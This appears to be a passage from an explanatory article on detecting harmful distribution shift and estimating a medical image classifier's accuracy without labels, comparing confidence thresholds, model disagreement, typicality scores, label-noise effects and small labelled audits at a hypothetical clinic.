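Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure can't distinguish a change in equipment from a change in the patients' anatomy, and they suggest adding records such as age and sex. The procedure also can't detect annotation shift, because that changes neither the images nor the classifier's outputs.

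### Large shifts that do no harm

Like a domain classifier, these tests may detect changes that are harmless. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) tested a model that detects tumours in microscope images. The reference was three hospitals with the same scanner, and the new sites were two others with different scanners.

| | First new site | Second new site |
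|---|---|---|
| Distance from the reference images (Mahalanobis), compared with ordinary variation | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in average confidence | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

The model worked slightly better at the site whose images had changed more by this measure. Average confidence was a better guide. The researchers calculated it as twice the average distance between the predicted tumour probability and 50%, so it is 0 if every prediction is 50% and 1 if every prediction is either 0% or 100%.

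The evidence for confidence is weaker than it looks. Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches from each of two new sites, and all 40 fitted the pattern, but batches from one site share the same scanner and staining, so there were in effect only two cases. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, two quantities would move in the same direction as each other at both sites a quarter of the time by chance. Each batch was also half tumour and half normal tissue. In ordinary use the mix of cases varies, which can change average confidence by itself.

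In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023) look for harmful shifts by training new classifiers to match the original labels on the training images but contradict the original model on the new images wherever possible. Matching the labels takes priority because, with m new images, each contradiction has a weight of 1/(m + 1), so contradicting the model on all of them counts for less than matching one more training label.

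If the training data determine how to classify images like the new ones, the new classifiers can't disagree with the model on those images without making mistakes on familiar ones. If they disagree with it much more often on C's photographs than on unseen photographs from A, the training data don't determine the answers at C. In the researchers' experiments, this test outperformed earlier ones, particularly when only about ten new images were available, so a clinic could run it on its first day. Frequent disagreement at C shows only that the training data don't support the original model's answers there, which may still be right.

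Ginsberg and colleagues state that only covariate shift can be identified without labels, although the methods above identify prevalence shift. The disagreement is about assumptions. Unlabelled images can show that P(X) has changed, but identifying which kind of shift changed it requires assuming that something else stayed the same.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy without labels is the model's average confidence. This equals the accuracy when the model is well calibrated, but models calibrated at one site rarely stay calibrated at another.

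Garg and colleagues therefore use a threshold. Suppose the model gets 100 of 1,000 test photographs from clinic A wrong, and its confidence is below 70% on exactly 100 of the 1,000. The threshold is then 70%. If the model's confidence is below 70% on 220 of clinic C's 1,000 photographs, the estimated accuracy there is 78%. The estimate is correct if the number of photographs below the threshold equals the number of errors, even if they are not the same photographs.

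The researchers compared this method with average confidence and with disagreement between two models. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after they had calibrated the models on familiar images:

| Images | Average confidence | Disagreement between two models | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
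| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| 17 classes of living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| 17 classes of living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| 26 classes of objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

(The thresholded figures use the entropy of the predicted probabilities instead of the highest probability. The principle is the same.)

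The threshold worked best throughout, but its error of 11 to 18 points on new subtypes is as large as the drop the hospital wants to detect. Clinic C would have this problem if it treated lesion types that clinic A never sees.

The method assumes that the share of images below the threshold also matches the error rate at the new site. Garg and colleagues prove this for a simple artificial task in which a model relies partly on a real sign of the class and partly on a shortcut, and only the shortcut's reliability changes. If the real sign also weakens at the new site, the method overestimates accuracy. This could happen at a clinic where dim light makes the signs of cancer fainter.

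The threshold also depends on clinic A's test labels. If the model is always right but 10% of A's test labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 90%. The method would then treat the least confident 10% of predictions at A as errors, and would predict nonexistent errors at clinic C.

A single threshold may also suit one class better than another, so its estimate can drift when the mix of cases changes. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) introduces MOVAL, a tool for medical images that calibrates confidence separately for each class. Its estimates of classification accuracy had 36.4% less error than those of existing methods. Separate calibration makes MOVAL less sensitive to changes in the mix of cases, but MOVAL is mainly meant to estimate accuracy when scanners or other imaging conditions change.

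### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The disagreement method in the table trains two models on the same data from different random starting points and uses how often they disagree as an estimate of the error rate. The two rates can be equal. Suppose 80% of a group of similar lesions are malignant, and any newly trained model has an 80% chance of calling each of them malignant. Two such models disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of these lesions, and a single model is wrong on 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%.

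The calculation works only if, at the new site, the share of models that choose a class matches the share of lesions that belong to it. If dim light hides the signs of melanoma, every model may call the same melanomas benign. The models would then rarely disagree, and the estimated error rate would be close to zero even though they were missing melanomas. Models that all learned the same labelling mistakes from clinic A would also agree.

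A related method uses agreement only to scale the accuracy measured at the old site. If a model is 90% accurate at clinic A and agrees with other models on 95% of photographs there but 85% at C, its estimated accuracy at C is 90% × 85/95 = 81%. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) used this calculation to choose among networks for recognising blood cells. With equal numbers of each cell type, the estimates had a correlation of 0.88 with the networks' true performance on the new images, compared with 0.27 for accuracy on familiar images. The entropy of a network's predictions did about as well, at 0.89, and can be calculated without using other networks.

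When the mix of cell types was uneven, as it is in real blood, entropy consistently failed. The researchers did not test agreement under those conditions. They conclude that nobody has yet shown how to reliably choose a network without labels when the mix changes.

### Each estimate is right about one cause

A recent experiment on tables of customer data shows what happens when an estimator assumes the wrong cause. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, used a model that predicts which users of a music service will cancel. They compared two ways of estimating its current F1 score from old labelled data:

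- **Reweighting** counts old users more heavily if they resemble the current ones. It assumes that users with the same recorded data are still equally likely to cancel.
- **Optimal transport** pairs each current record with an old one and carries over the outcome. It assumes that the users are the same and only the recording of their data has changed.

The researchers then created two kinds of change. In one, more users had become less active. In the other, a software fault set the recorded activity of half the users to zero, although many of them were still active. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, with a baseline that assumes the score hasn't changed:

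| What changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of the data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator did well only when its assumption was true, and otherwise did worse than the baseline of making no estimate. When both things changed, the baseline did best, perhaps because the effects of the two changes on the score partly cancelled out.

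Clinic C has the same problem with images, which can change because its patients have a higher share of suspicious-looking lesions or because a new phone makes the same lesions look different. Leest and colleagues recommend monitoring the steps that produce the data to record faults directly. The clinic could log the lamp, phone, camera settings and software version for every photograph, and any change in which patients other doctors refer. These records would help the hospital decide which assumption is reasonable, but they would not measure accuracy.

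Some methods allow both kinds of change within limits. Chen, Zaharia and Zou assume that the mix of classes and a few recorded properties can change together, but that among examples with the same class and the same values of those few properties, everything else stays the same. For example, the share of customers who cancel might rise in some states and fall in others. They prove that unlabelled data can reveal such a change if the remaining properties differ enough between the classes. On real shifts, their method reduced the error in performance estimates by up to 66%. The method needs a table of properties, so the clinic would have to describe its photographs by measurements such as brightness, age and body site. Only a few of these could change at once.

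### Errors that the model makes with confidence

Confidence-based methods are least useful for errors that the model makes confidently. Shin and Kim (2026) explain part of the problem in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. A network represents each image internally with hundreds of numbers, but its confidence is a single number calculated from them. Two images can therefore have the same confidence even if one is typical of the predicted class and the other is unlike any image in that class.

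Their method, CANARY, adds a measure of how typical the image is. It first removes the main directions in which the training images vary, because confidence already reflects most of the class information in them. It then uses what remains to measure the distance from the new image to its 100th-nearest neighbour among the correctly classified training images of the predicted class, and treats a large distance as a warning. Finally, it combines the distance with confidence, using a weight chosen on familiar images.

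Shin and Kim compared CANARY with plain confidence in 385 combinations of network and changed images. CANARY ranked correct predictions above wrong ones at least as well as confidence did in 382 of them, but the improvements were small. AUROC rose from 0.832 to 0.841 for one of the weaker networks and from 0.854 to 0.855 for one of the stronger ones.

The method can't detect an error when the image looks typical of the wrong class, as a melanoma in dim light might look like an ordinary mole. It could also fail when training labels are wrong. If the network has memorised melanomas recorded as moles, these count as correctly classified moles, and similar melanomas at clinic C would then seem typical of moles. The researchers tested the method on everyday photographs and did not examine this case.

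### When the training labels were wrong

Across many datasets, models that are more accurate on familiar data also tend to be more accurate on changed data. This pattern is a reason to choose the version of a model that scores best at the old site. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that label noise can reverse the pattern.

In one experiment, the researchers trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was less than 5. They flipped some of the labels and coloured the digits so that colour was partly related to the label. The networks trained until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones, and were then tested on digits whose colour was less informative. When few labels were wrong, the networks that did better on digits coloured as in training also did better on these new digits, but when many labels were wrong, they did worse on them.

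The result was the same for satellite images in which the region was related to the label. The researchers trained more than 400 networks:

| Training | Relation between familiar and changed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct labels, all fitted | Positive |
| Half the labels randomly replaced, all fitted | Negative |
| Half the labels randomly replaced, not all fitted (for example, stopped early) | Positive, but weaker |

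To fit a wrong label, a network has to use incidental details of the image, because the relevant features point to another class. Relying on these details may do little harm on familiar images, but at a new site the details change, and the predictions change with them. In the researchers' simulations with label noise, larger training sets raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on changed data, because they also contained more wrong labels to memorise.

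If clinic A's training labels are noisy, the model version that scores best at A could therefore be the worst choice for clinic C. Estimates that scale A's accuracy by agreement may fail too, since they rely on a similar regularity. But noise in half the labels is extreme, and the reversal required both a shortcut and complete memorisation. Nobody seems to have tested for it on medical images yet.

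Noisy training labels also affect out-of-distribution detectors, which score how unlike the training data each image is. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, applied 20 such detectors to 396 classifiers, most of them trained on noisy labels. When 9% of the labels in CIFAR-10 were wrong, the median AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images fell by more than 5%. At the same noise rate, random errors harmed detection more than real annotators' mistakes did.

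Their most important finding for diagnosis is that most detectors could hardly distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the classifier got wrong. The score based on plain confidence had a median AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance, and only four of the 20 detectors reached a median of 0.6. A model trained on wrong labels makes more mistakes on familiar images, and a detector will tend to flag those images as unfamiliar. The hospital could then buy new lamps when the fault was in clinic A's records.

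The four best detectors compare an image's internal features with those of the training images and depend less on the predicted class. Stopping training early also helped almost all the detectors. Even with networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained to recognise bird species or aircraft models, all 20 detectors still confused mistakes with unfamiliar classes.

*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) compared networks trained on noisy labels with networks trained on clean ones, to separate the effect of noise from that of ambiguous images. Misclassified familiar images again overlapped with unfamiliar ones at low confidence. Different training methods also tended to fail on the same familiar images, so the overlap is not specific to one method. *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2025) proposes a detector for noisy training labels that combines a correction to the training loss with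 a simplified representation of the images.

### What a hundred reference labels add

A few reference labels from clinic C can settle questions that unlabelled photographs cannot, however many there are. Suppose a panel classifies 20 randomly chosen photographs from the 420 that the model called malignant. If C just sees more cancer, about 17 of the 20 lesions should be malignant. If the lamps make benign lesions look suspicious, about 9 should be. Choosing the first explanation when the panel finds 13 or more malignant lesions, and the second otherwise, would be wrong less than 4% of the time whichever explanation is true.

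Twenty labels are not enough to exclude everything in between. Under the third explanation in the table, where P(Y|X) stays the same, about 14 of the 20 lesions would be malignant. The hospital therefore does better to have the panel classify 50 of the 420 photographs and 50 of the 580 that the model called benign. Suppose that 21 of the first 50 and 2 of the second 50 are malignant. Weighting each group by its size, as in an audit of test labels, gives

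accuracy = 0.42 × 21/50 + 0.58 × 48/50 = 73%

The 95% interval, about 67% to 80%, includes the 74% expected if the lamps are the cause and excludes 86% and 90%. From the same labels, the estimated share of malignant lesions is 20% (0.42 × 21/50 + 0.58 × 2/50) and the estimated specificity is 70%. The mix of cases is therefore the same as at clinic A, and the model raises more false alarms. The estimated sensitivity, 88%, is much less certain because it depends on only two missed cancers.

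The labels don't prove that the lamps cause the false alarms, because clinic C may see kinds of benign lesion that look suspicious in any light. Staff could test whether the lamps are the cause by photographing some of the misclassified lesions again under a standard lamp.

The unlabelled photographs are still useful because the weights of 0.42 and 0.58 come from all 1,000 of them. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) develops more general ways to combine a small labelled set with a large unlabelled one to estimate sensitivity, false-alarm rates and AUC, including when the inputs in the two sets differ.

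Greater precision requires many more labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies a related task, in which a model lists the classes an image might belong to and the list must contain the right one at a guaranteed rate for every class. If any kind of shift is possible, unlabelled images are not enough to provide this guarantee, but a labelled sample is. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many labels. Rare classes require larger samples. At clinic C, where 20% of lesions are malignant, the panel would have to classify about 250 randomly chosen photographs to examine 50 malignant lesions.

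With only a hundred labels, the hospital should measure the model's accuracy before considering retraining. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* warns that a flexible model retrained on a few labels from the new site may learn their random errors and become overconfident.
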